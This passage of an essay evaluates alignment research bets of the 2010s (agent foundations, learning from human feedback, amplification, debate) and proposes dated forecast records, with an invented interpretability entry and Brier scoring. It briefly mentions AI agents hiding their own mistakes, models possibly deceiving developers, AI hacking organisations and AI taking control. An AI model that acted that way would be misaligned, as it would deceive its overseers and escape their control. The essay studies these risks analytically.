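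This calculation also shows a gap in the 2017 assessment that a critic could have found at the time. A funder needs to know both *m* and *p*, but Dewey gave no figure for *m*. If *m* is 25% and *p* is 10%, the chance of significant help is only 2.5%. Advocates of the research also needed to supply a figure for *m*, since MIRI might have been right about what a finished theory could do and still far too hopeful about finishing it.

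The sceptics deserve more credit for their reasons than for the result. Dewey and the advisers expected the theory to fit badly if advanced AI came soon and grew out of existing machine learning, and AI did develop that way. This is some evidence that they understood the research, even though the conditional credences remain untested.

### The dispute in 2026

Ngo calls agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at the kind of understanding that produces scientific revolutions. He gave it little weight for his first five years in AI safety and took it up about two years before writing, so he admits that readers could see him as promoting his own work. In *What just happened?* he suggests that developers might build general AI from neural networks without understanding intelligence, and then need a theory of intelligence to align it. The 2017 debate largely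 overlooked this use for the theory.

He also defends MIRI's plan because it could "fail gracefully". Its first step was to solve theoretical problems, and if that went badly, nobody would have built anything dangerous. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value. Failure of the first does no harm, but failure of the second leaves behind technology that does 10 units of harm. Their expected values are

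0.10 × 100 = 10 and 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 10 = 1.

The first is a much better bet, though a list of successes and failures would make the two look equal.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with MIRI about strategy since 2004, is more worried about what would have happened if the theory had succeeded. MIRI had planned to use it to build a superintelligent AI with a small team. He thinks this was a bad plan even apart from the technical difficulty, because a small group working quickly and in secret can't check its own work well enough. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure and found years later that one of the assumptions was wrong, even with a whole field looking for errors. Another participant answered that MIRI could have tried to solve the problem and built nothing unless it succeeded. Dai doubted that such a team could tell whether it had solved the problem.

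If Dai is right, the first project in the example is worth less than it seems. Suppose a finished theory were equally likely to produce 100 units of value or 300 units of harm. Success would then be worth −100 on average, and the project would be worth −10.

Dai believes that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to build such an AI, and Ngo asked him for evidence that MIRI still intended this. Dai cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and something a former MIRI researcher had told him. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI designed for a particular task. The bylaws that MIRI adopted in 2013 allowed it to build a superintelligent AI "as necessary". The documents therefore support Dai's claim better for 2013 than for 2016. His objection is also to MIRI's strategy as a whole, so a funder could have accepted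 it and still paid for work on theorems.

Others doubt that the theory Ngo wants can exist. One commenter thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for anything resembling physics, so any neat theory of it would need absurd simplifications. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He conceded that some subjects really are messy and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

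One early contributor, whose work led to a result about programs that cooperate after proving things about each other's code, was blunter. He loves the subject but considers it "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AI that companies are building. He left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding. His opinion is more persuasive because he has good reason to want the work to look important. By contrast, an employee quoted in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee was answering a question about why people should donate to MIRI.

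### The verdict on agent foundations

- **Were its claims true?** The theorems appear sound, with high confidence. The critics here dispute their relevance, and the outside reviewer of logical induction was very positive. The larger claim, that developers who lack such a theory will probably cause a catastrophe, is still open.
- **Did it prove useful?** It was not useful to developers by 2026, with high confidence. It was useful to other theorists and probably to philosophers, with moderate confidence.
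- **Was it a good research bet in 2017?** It was a good bet as a small part of a varied set of grants, with moderate confidence. The work was cheap, few others would fund it, and it would have been valuable if AI had developed differently. The evidence of 2017 did not justify making it the field's main approach.
- **Did the researchers change course soon enough?** Probably, but with low confidence. MIRI reduced its emphasis on agent foundations before the first GPT model appeared, and admitted within four years that the replacement had failed. But that replacement also avoided mainstream machine learning, and outsiders can't check how MIRI responded to the evidence because most of the work was private.

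### Learning from human feedback as seen in 2017

Dewey preferred an alternative he called learning to reason from humans, and he took much of the idea from Christiano. Researchers would train an AI system to reason in steps that people had demonstrated or would approve of. For the system to make a very harmful decision, people would have to endorse a whole series of steps leading to it. Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that other research, especially this approach, was more promising than agent foundations.

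Christiano argued that a system would not need a perfect understanding of people, since even a vague one is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. A system that was roughly right about their wishes would also tend to ask before doing something drastic and avoid manipulating them, and people could then correct what it still got wrong. He compared the right behaviour to a point inside a huge crater of acceptable behaviour, where the designer only had to land somewhere in the crater.

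Dewey also had practical reasons. The approach suited existing AI research, and he strongly expected it to be of some use for early advanced systems. Researchers could teach a system to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people more often in them. If they did need deeper theory, they would probably learn this in time from failures in weaker systems. He made an exception for systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to stop doing so.

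He called these arguments "pretty loose" and gave reasons for not going above 75%. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more capable than people, parts of agent foundations might turn out to be necessary (though he thought this unlikely), and hardly anyone had worked on the question.

Some experts expected less of the simpler method that developers later used. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later recalled that he had not expected it to produce a good chatbot, because using reinforcement learning alone "seemed too easy". Although this is a recollection, he had little reason to invent it, since he was admitting a mistake.

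### What the researchers delivered

By 2022 learning from human feedback was working well with language models, as Christiano later said he had expected. People still argue about which part of the training mattered most. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing people's preference for a small InstructGPT model over a much larger GPT-3. Beth Barnes noted that this comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on labellers' judgments. The dispute has little effect on this verdict, since examples of good conversations are also a form of human feedback.

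InstructGPT differed from what Dewey had described. He contrasted his approach with ordinary machine learning, in which a system develops its own way of making decisions as it learns to score well. People training InstructGPT demonstrated or compared finished answers but did not approve the reasoning that produced them, so the safety argument about a chain of endorsed steps does not apply to it. Dewey was right that human feedback would be useful for such systems, but InstructGPT's success is only weak evidence for his argument that it would make them safe.

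#### The parts that did not arrive as described

Christiano, Irving and Leike each proposed what to do at the next step, when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

Christiano's line of research was iterated amplification. Suppose a person has to decide whether a long computer program is safe, and has an AI model that can reliably check a single page. The person divides the program into pages, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of the new model to check something larger, and the process repeats. Christiano hoped that if each model safely imitates a careful person with assistants, the last one will be safe and far more capable than the first. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the difficult part in the interactions between the copies. Every page might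 look harmless even though the pages together do something dangerous.

Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and each tries to expose the other's errors. Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate more capable ones.

In *What just happened?* Ngo writes that the engineering soon diverged from these ideas. Christiano's theoretical argument relied on imitation being safe, but every paper that applied the method to language models added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to study supervision in a more principled way, and neither got far. At Anthropic, he says, researchers handed more and more of the judging to AI models, which rated answers, wrote tests and searched for weaknesses.

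This resembles Leike's proposal in that AI helps evaluate AI. But Ngo sees no principled way for people to check the results, and he doubts that Anthropic can reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. He credits debate with some substantial theoretical results, although he had not yet evaluated the main theory behind it.

A fair judge has to treat these ideas the same way as agent foundations. Nobody developed iterated amplification to maturity and then found that it failed, so its absence from current AI systems is weak evidence about whether it could have worked. It is stronger evidence that the plan was slower or harder to carry out than its supporters expected, or that companies had little reason to pursue it once products built with the simpler method were selling.

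#### What the success can show

Many people treat InstructGPT and ChatGPT as proof that the bet of 2017 was brilliant. But a success reveals little if informed people already thought it likely. Suppose one person in 2017 gave learning from human feedback a 90% chance of becoming a standard tool, which roughly fits Dewey's remark that he would be very surprised if it had no use. Suppose another gave it 60%. Both figures are invented. If a judge begins by thinking that either was equally likely to have the better estimate, the success changes the odds to

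0.90 : 0.60 = 60 : 40.

This is the same small shift that the failure of agent foundations produced, again because both people thought the actual result was the more likely one. Someone who gave the method only a 10% chance would lose much more credibility, because the odds against that person's estimate would become 9 to 1.

### Correct predictions and a disputed strategy

Ngo separates Christiano's predictions from the strategy that people built on them. He thinks events have confirmed the prediction that people could get close to general AI without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence, but he considers the strategy a failure. He says the alignment community wanted to speed up alignment research relative to research that makes AI more capable, and did the opposite.

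Ngo blames part of this on Christiano's framework, which treated work on existing methods as an alternative to understanding intelligence and so left out the combination of the two that Ngo now favours. He also blames Christiano for joining OpenAI and never publicly criticising it while he was there. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

Some replies debate whether the strategy failed at all. One commenter thought that the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei had predicted events better than any other, and that technical safety work had become surprisingly good. Ngo found this strange, given that AI systems had hacked real organisations. When the commenter listed the research she considered most promising, Ngo pointed out that none of it belonged to the approach she was defending.

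The leader of Anthropic's team for supervising advanced AI accepted that people need to distinguish good luck from useful safety work. He thought there had been plenty of luck, but that the work had also helped. His plan spans successive generations of AI and requires, among other things, that none of them takes control. Ngo considers this fragile because developers have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking control, and could believe the plan was working until it failed. He was also wary of concluding that a strategy is good because things have gone better than expected, which would be outcome bias if the success came from luck.

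Another reply warns against outcome bias in the opposite direction. It argues that capabilities may have advanced faster because they were easier to advance, and that drawing attention to general AI was always going to persuade some people to race towards it. If so, the bad ratio does not show that anyone made a mistake. To show that, Ngo would have to describe another strategy that people could have followed in 2017 and had good reason to think would do better. He does suggest standards that researchers could have applied at the time, such as saying publicly what their decisions depended on and refusing to do work they would not want the whole field to copy. Critics can discuss these standards without relying on how language models turned out.

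WebGPT was a version of GPT that could search the web. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who led the project, presenting it partly as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved at the time that this was a poor argument. If messages from the time confirm that objection, they would be better evidence of a mistake than the later success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI developed from WebGPT.

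A separate question is whether learning from human feedback sped up AI capabilities, and whether that was harmful. Ngo thinks the launch of ChatGPT accelerated the field more than almost any other event. Christiano thinks the method mattered little to that launch, and that delaying such work would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. To settle this, a judge would have to know when other companies would have released a similar product and what would have followed. The verdict below leaves this question open.

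### The verdict on learning from human feedback

- **Were its claims true?** People can use their judgments to train capable AI systems to do roughly what they want, with high confidence. Nobody has yet shown that this can be extended to systems whose work people can't check.
- **Did it prove useful?** It was very useful for turning language models into products, with very high confidence. Its value as a first step towards supervising much more capable AI was unproven in 2026.
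- **Was it a good research bet in 2017?** Yes, with fairly high confidence. It suited existing methods, would have helped with several possible kinds of AI, and could reveal problems early. The wider plan was also worth trying, but with only moderate confidence, because even its supporters called the arguments loose.
- **Did the researchers change course soon enough?** The record is mixed, and confidence is low. Christiano left OpenAI for theoretical research and later listed several of his own mistakes. Irving moved to a government institute, partly because he found it uneasy to do safety work that also sped up AI. But the companies kept improving the first step while the later ones lagged, and Ngo found few public accounts by the field's leaders of what they had got wrong.

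## Recording research bets so that they can be judged later

People judging the alignment research of the 2010s usually have to guess how likely success looked at the start, because few researchers or funders wrote down a probability. Anyone who starts a project now can spare later judges this guesswork by writing a short record of the decision before the results arrive. Dewey's 2017 essay on agent foundations is a good model because it gives dated credences and the reasons behind them.

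### What to write down

A useful record covers:

- the decision, with its date and cost
- the alternatives that the decider turned down, and why
- the kind of AI system that the work assumes
- credences for named results, each with a deadline
- what would count as failure, and what the researchers will do then
- the reasons for the decision, including the best reasons against it

Recording the rejected alternatives matters because a failed project may still have been the best one available. If each project's assumption about AI is also recorded, later judges can see which projects depended on the same guess and so shouldn't count as independent bets.

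Each forecast needs a test that a stranger could apply. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. They also note that forecasters whose predictions seem to be failing tend to say that the event almost happened, which is harder when the forecast has a clear threshold, or that it will happen eventually, which is harder when it has a deadline.

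The researchers should also keep a copy where they can't edit it, and add any later thoughts as dated notes.

### A sample entry

The example below is an invented project in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes another network's internal activity as a mixture of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can understand. The alternative is a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to detect one thing in the network's activity.

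Published tests of sparse autoencoders have been discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results from simpler methods on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. A team that still wanted to use the method might write this:

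| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | On 14 December 2026 three researchers start a one-year project, costing $600,000, to test whether sparse autoencoders help people catch AI agents that hide their own mistakes. |
| Alternatives turned down | Better linear probes: cheap, but two other groups are working on them. A second model that reads the agent's written reasoning: useful now, but only while agents write their reasoning down. |
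| AI system assumed | A large neural network that acts as an agent, and whose developer lets the team read its internal activity. |
| Forecast 1 | The team finishes comparing the two tools by 30 November 2027: 85%. |
| Forecast 2 | If it finishes, the autoencoder catches at least 5 percentage points more hidden mistakes than the probe, at the same rate of false alarms, on kinds of mistake that neither tool has met: 20%. |
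| Forecast 3 | If it finishes, reviewers who see the autoencoder's features explain more of the mistakes correctly than reviewers who don't: 40%. |
| Forecast 4 | By 31 December 2028 a developer of leading models says publicly that it uses such a detector: 5%. |
| Failure | The results of forecasts 2 and 3 both go against the autoencoder. The team then publishes the results and stops using autoencoders for this purpose. |
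| Reasons for | A probe needs examples of what it is looking for, and nobody has examples of every way to hide a mistake. A clear negative result would save other groups money. |
| Reasons against | Simpler tools have matched autoencoders before. Agents may hide mistakes differently in staged tests and in real work. |
| Scoring | A researcher at another organisation, who has made her own forecasts, scores the entry in January 2028 and January 2029. |

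Forecasts 1 and 2 together give a 17% chance (0.85 × 0.20) that the team will finish and the autoencoder will win. Dewey's essay had no counterpart to forecast 1.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the usual measure of how close forecasts came to what happened. For one forecast it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the team finishes on time, the autoencoder fails to beat the probe, its features do help reviewers, and no developer adopts it:

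| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparison finished | 0.85 | Yes | 0.0225 |
| 2. Autoencoder beats probe | 0.20 | No | 0.0400 |
| 3. Features help reviewers | 0.40 | Yes | 0.3600 |
| 4. Developer adopts it | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.106 |

If the team had not finished, the scorer would leave out forecasts 2 and 3, because their condition was not met.

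The score measures only how accurate the forecasts were. The team did well on forecast 2 because it expected the autoencoder to lose. The score doesn't show whether the team should have spent $600,000 on a 17% chance of a win, which depends on how much a win would have been worth.

A good average can also come from easy questions. Suppose the team had added 16 near-certain predictions, such as that all its members would still have jobs in March, and given each a 99% chance. If all 16 came true, each would score 0.0001, and the average over 20 forecasts would fall from 0.106 to 0.021, a fivefold improvement that wouldn't reflect any better understanding of autoencoders.

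A little algebra shows why. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when f equals p, so people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The second part depends on the question, and is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance but about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance.

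Comparing people on the same questions removes this problem. Suppose the outside scorer agreed with the team on everything except forecast 2, where she said 60%. She gets 0.36 for it and the team gets 0.04, so her average is 0.186. But the whole difference comes from one event. The team gave the autoencoder an 80% chance of losing and she gave it 40%, so the result favours the team's estimate by only two to one. It takes many separate questions to show who forecasts better.

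### Whether advance forecasts help

*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) makes the best-known case for collecting forecasts of research results. People usually decide how surprising a result is after they have seen it, when hindsight bias makes it hard to say what they would have expected. In Times Higher Education's *Prediction markets offered as boost to science integrity*, DellaVigna said that readers can go from "Oh, that's interesting" to "I knew it already" in a split second.

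DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt expect three benefits from forecasts of research results. Forecasts show which results really surprised the experts. They may also make journals more willing to publish null results, since a finding of no effect is informative if experts had predicted a large one. And researchers who know how accurate their colleagues' forecasts are can use those forecasts to choose which experiments to run. The evidence so far goes against the second benefit, since economists who rated invented studies were harsher on null results that specialists had not expected.

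The three economists also set up a website where researchers can collect forecasts before their results are known. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the site's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Among the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect well. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other academics, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

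Forecasters have been too hopeful about replications as well. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on prediction markets in which people traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so the price served as an estimate of the probability of replication. The markets implied that 70% of the studies would replicate, and a survey of the traders gave 65%, but only 57% did. Funders should probably expect the credences in research proposals to be somewhat high too.

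#### What forecasters remember

Writing down a forecast does not stop people from misremembering it. Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on his work, many of the experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. This hindsight bias was weaker among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes also learned more from surprises, changing their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

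Tetlock had promised those experts anonymity, so they faced no consequences for bad forecasts. He and his colleagues later ran the winning team in a public forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies, and its members showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues think the prospect of being proved wrong in public makes people more careful. They may be right, but the team also trained its forecasters and put them into groups. The tournament also asked about matters such as oil prices and changes of government, which are settled much sooner than most research bets.

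#### Forecasts of AI experiments

AI researchers have recently begun to test how well people and language models predict the results of experiments in their field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had worked better. Five experts considered each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to look up older papers was right on 29 (64.4%).

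Seven pairs is a small difference, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But anyone who says researchers should have known an idea would fail has to explain why specialists do so badly when they don't already know the answer.

Wen and colleagues found that models without the extra training did no better than chance. Their trained system reached 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy from a much smaller trained model.

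Without special training, newer models do fairly well on a different task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effect of 269 changes on a machine-learning system's score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results, and all five models underestimated large changes. The three models that had proposed the changes were no more optimistic about their own than about the others'. A funder could therefore ask a model for a second forecast at the start of a project, at almost no cost, and record it beside the applicant's.

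The strongest evidence for keeping records comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well a model could rank proposed experiments by their results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Across five kinds of research, the model averaged 0.506 without records of past experiments and 0.774 with records of similar ones. In one of the five, making the model reason for much longer raised its score only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records instead raised it to 0.892.

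It is less clear whether writing down predictions improves the research itself. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made one model think for longer between experiments, and found that it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. The model then needed about 1.4 times less computing power to reach the same results, but the uncertainty range of 0.9 to 2.2 includes no saving, and the extra thinking alone could explain any gain.

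All of these AI studies concern measured scores on well-defined tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether people or models can predict which line of alignment research will matter in ten years.

### Reviews the field has already tried

People in and around alignment research have sometimes gone back to judge earlier decisions, mostly without forecasts to compare with the results.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to people and small organisations, many of them working on risks from AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) judged 23 of its grants, worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them. He relied mainly on short internet searches.

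| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The success rate depends heavily on how the last row is treated. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations, but the rate rises to 11 of 17 (65%) without the six grants that Sempere could find little about. When he followed up on some of the obscure grants, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or just hard to find. The overall result disappointed him at first, but he saw that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

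The Long-Term Future Fund published reasons for many of its choices, as in *April 2019* (2019), its report on one of the two rounds, but Sempere found some of the reasoning opaque. Without numerical forecasts from the fund, he had to decide in 2021 what "expected" had meant, when he already knew the results. If the fund had recorded a probability of success for each grant, he could have checked whether 11 successes in 23 was above or below what it had predicted.

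LessWrong has held a yearly review since 2019. Each winter, users nominate, review and vote on posts that are one to two years old, to find the ones that have lasted. The votes a post received when it was new show how popular it was, but not what readers expected to come of it. The site has since added prediction markets on whether popular new posts will reach the top fifty in the review. These markets record expectations in advance, but only about how users will vote, and those voters can have hindsight bias.

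After reviewing its research on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving them less priority, about a year and a half after the method became popular. Simple probes had done better at a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The team doesn't seem to have published any numerical forecasts before the work, so outsiders can't tell how surprised it was or whether the original bet was reasonable.

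Some of the change in opinion is on record, however. Kantamneni and colleagues, including the DeepMind team's leader, Neel Nanda, had posted early results a few months before their paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that their findings were now "substantially more negative". A judge can compare the two dated versions to see what the evidence looked like at each point. Korznikov and colleagues released their 9% result in February 2026, so it cannot count for or against a decision made in March 2025.

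By December 2025 the team had changed how it chose projects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying the work to measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a safety goal. A team that writes down such a task before it starts has the most important part of a record for judging the project later.

### What records cost

Researchers can game a record by filling it with easy questions, wording forecasts so loosely that almost any result fits, or publishing only the entries that turned out well. A funder can prevent much of this by writing the questions itself and keeping every entry from the start. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but only once the results are in. An applicant who thinks a project has a 20% chance of success may still write 80% to win a grant, and accept a bad score three years later. The funder can reduce this problem by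 asking for forecasts after it has decided whether to award the grant, or by also asking someone who gains nothing from it.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents in a dispute agree in advance on a test and on how far each side will change its mind, so that a critic has a say in what counts as a fair question.

Writing down reasons may also make people overconfident. In *Can Investing Diaries Be Hazardous to Your Financial Health?*, Cipriano, Jiao and Gruca raise this worry about investors who keep diaries to avoid hindsight bias. They cite research in which people became more confident in a prediction after explaining it. The sample entry has a space for reasons against the project partly to counter this effect, although nobody has shown that a line or two is enough.

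Public records can also hurt people. Sempere kept most of his evaluations private because he thought grantees whose risky projects had failed might feel worse, or be treated badly, if he published them. A funder can keep entries sealed and publish only the totals, but this makes the totals harder for outsiders to check.

Records also favour work with results that are easy to count. A grant that Sempere counted as a success gave Robert Miles $39,000 for videos about alignment. Average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't measure whether the videos led to more researchers, donors or wider social change, which he said was what mattered. Forecasters can instead predict the judgment of people chosen in advance, such as whether two of three named researchers will say in 2029 that a result changed their own work. This is slower and more subjective than counting views, but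 closer to measuring what the work is meant to achieve.

Exploratory theory is the hardest kind of research to record as a bet. Someone starting on logical uncertainty in 2014 could not have forecast logical induction, because they would have had to invent it to describe it. But they could have forecast how others would react, for instance that by the end of 2017 a respected machine-learning researcher with no ties to MIRI would call one of its results a major advance. The enthusiastic review that Open Philanthropy received would have nearly settled that question.

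A funder can also make a forecast for a group of projects. If each of ten unrelated theories has a 10% chance of producing something that people outside the field use, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The funder can check this forecast later, but will learn little from it about any one theorist. A theorist who can't name even a likely reaction can still write down what they find confusing, what kind of AI they expect, and when they will next decide whether to continue.
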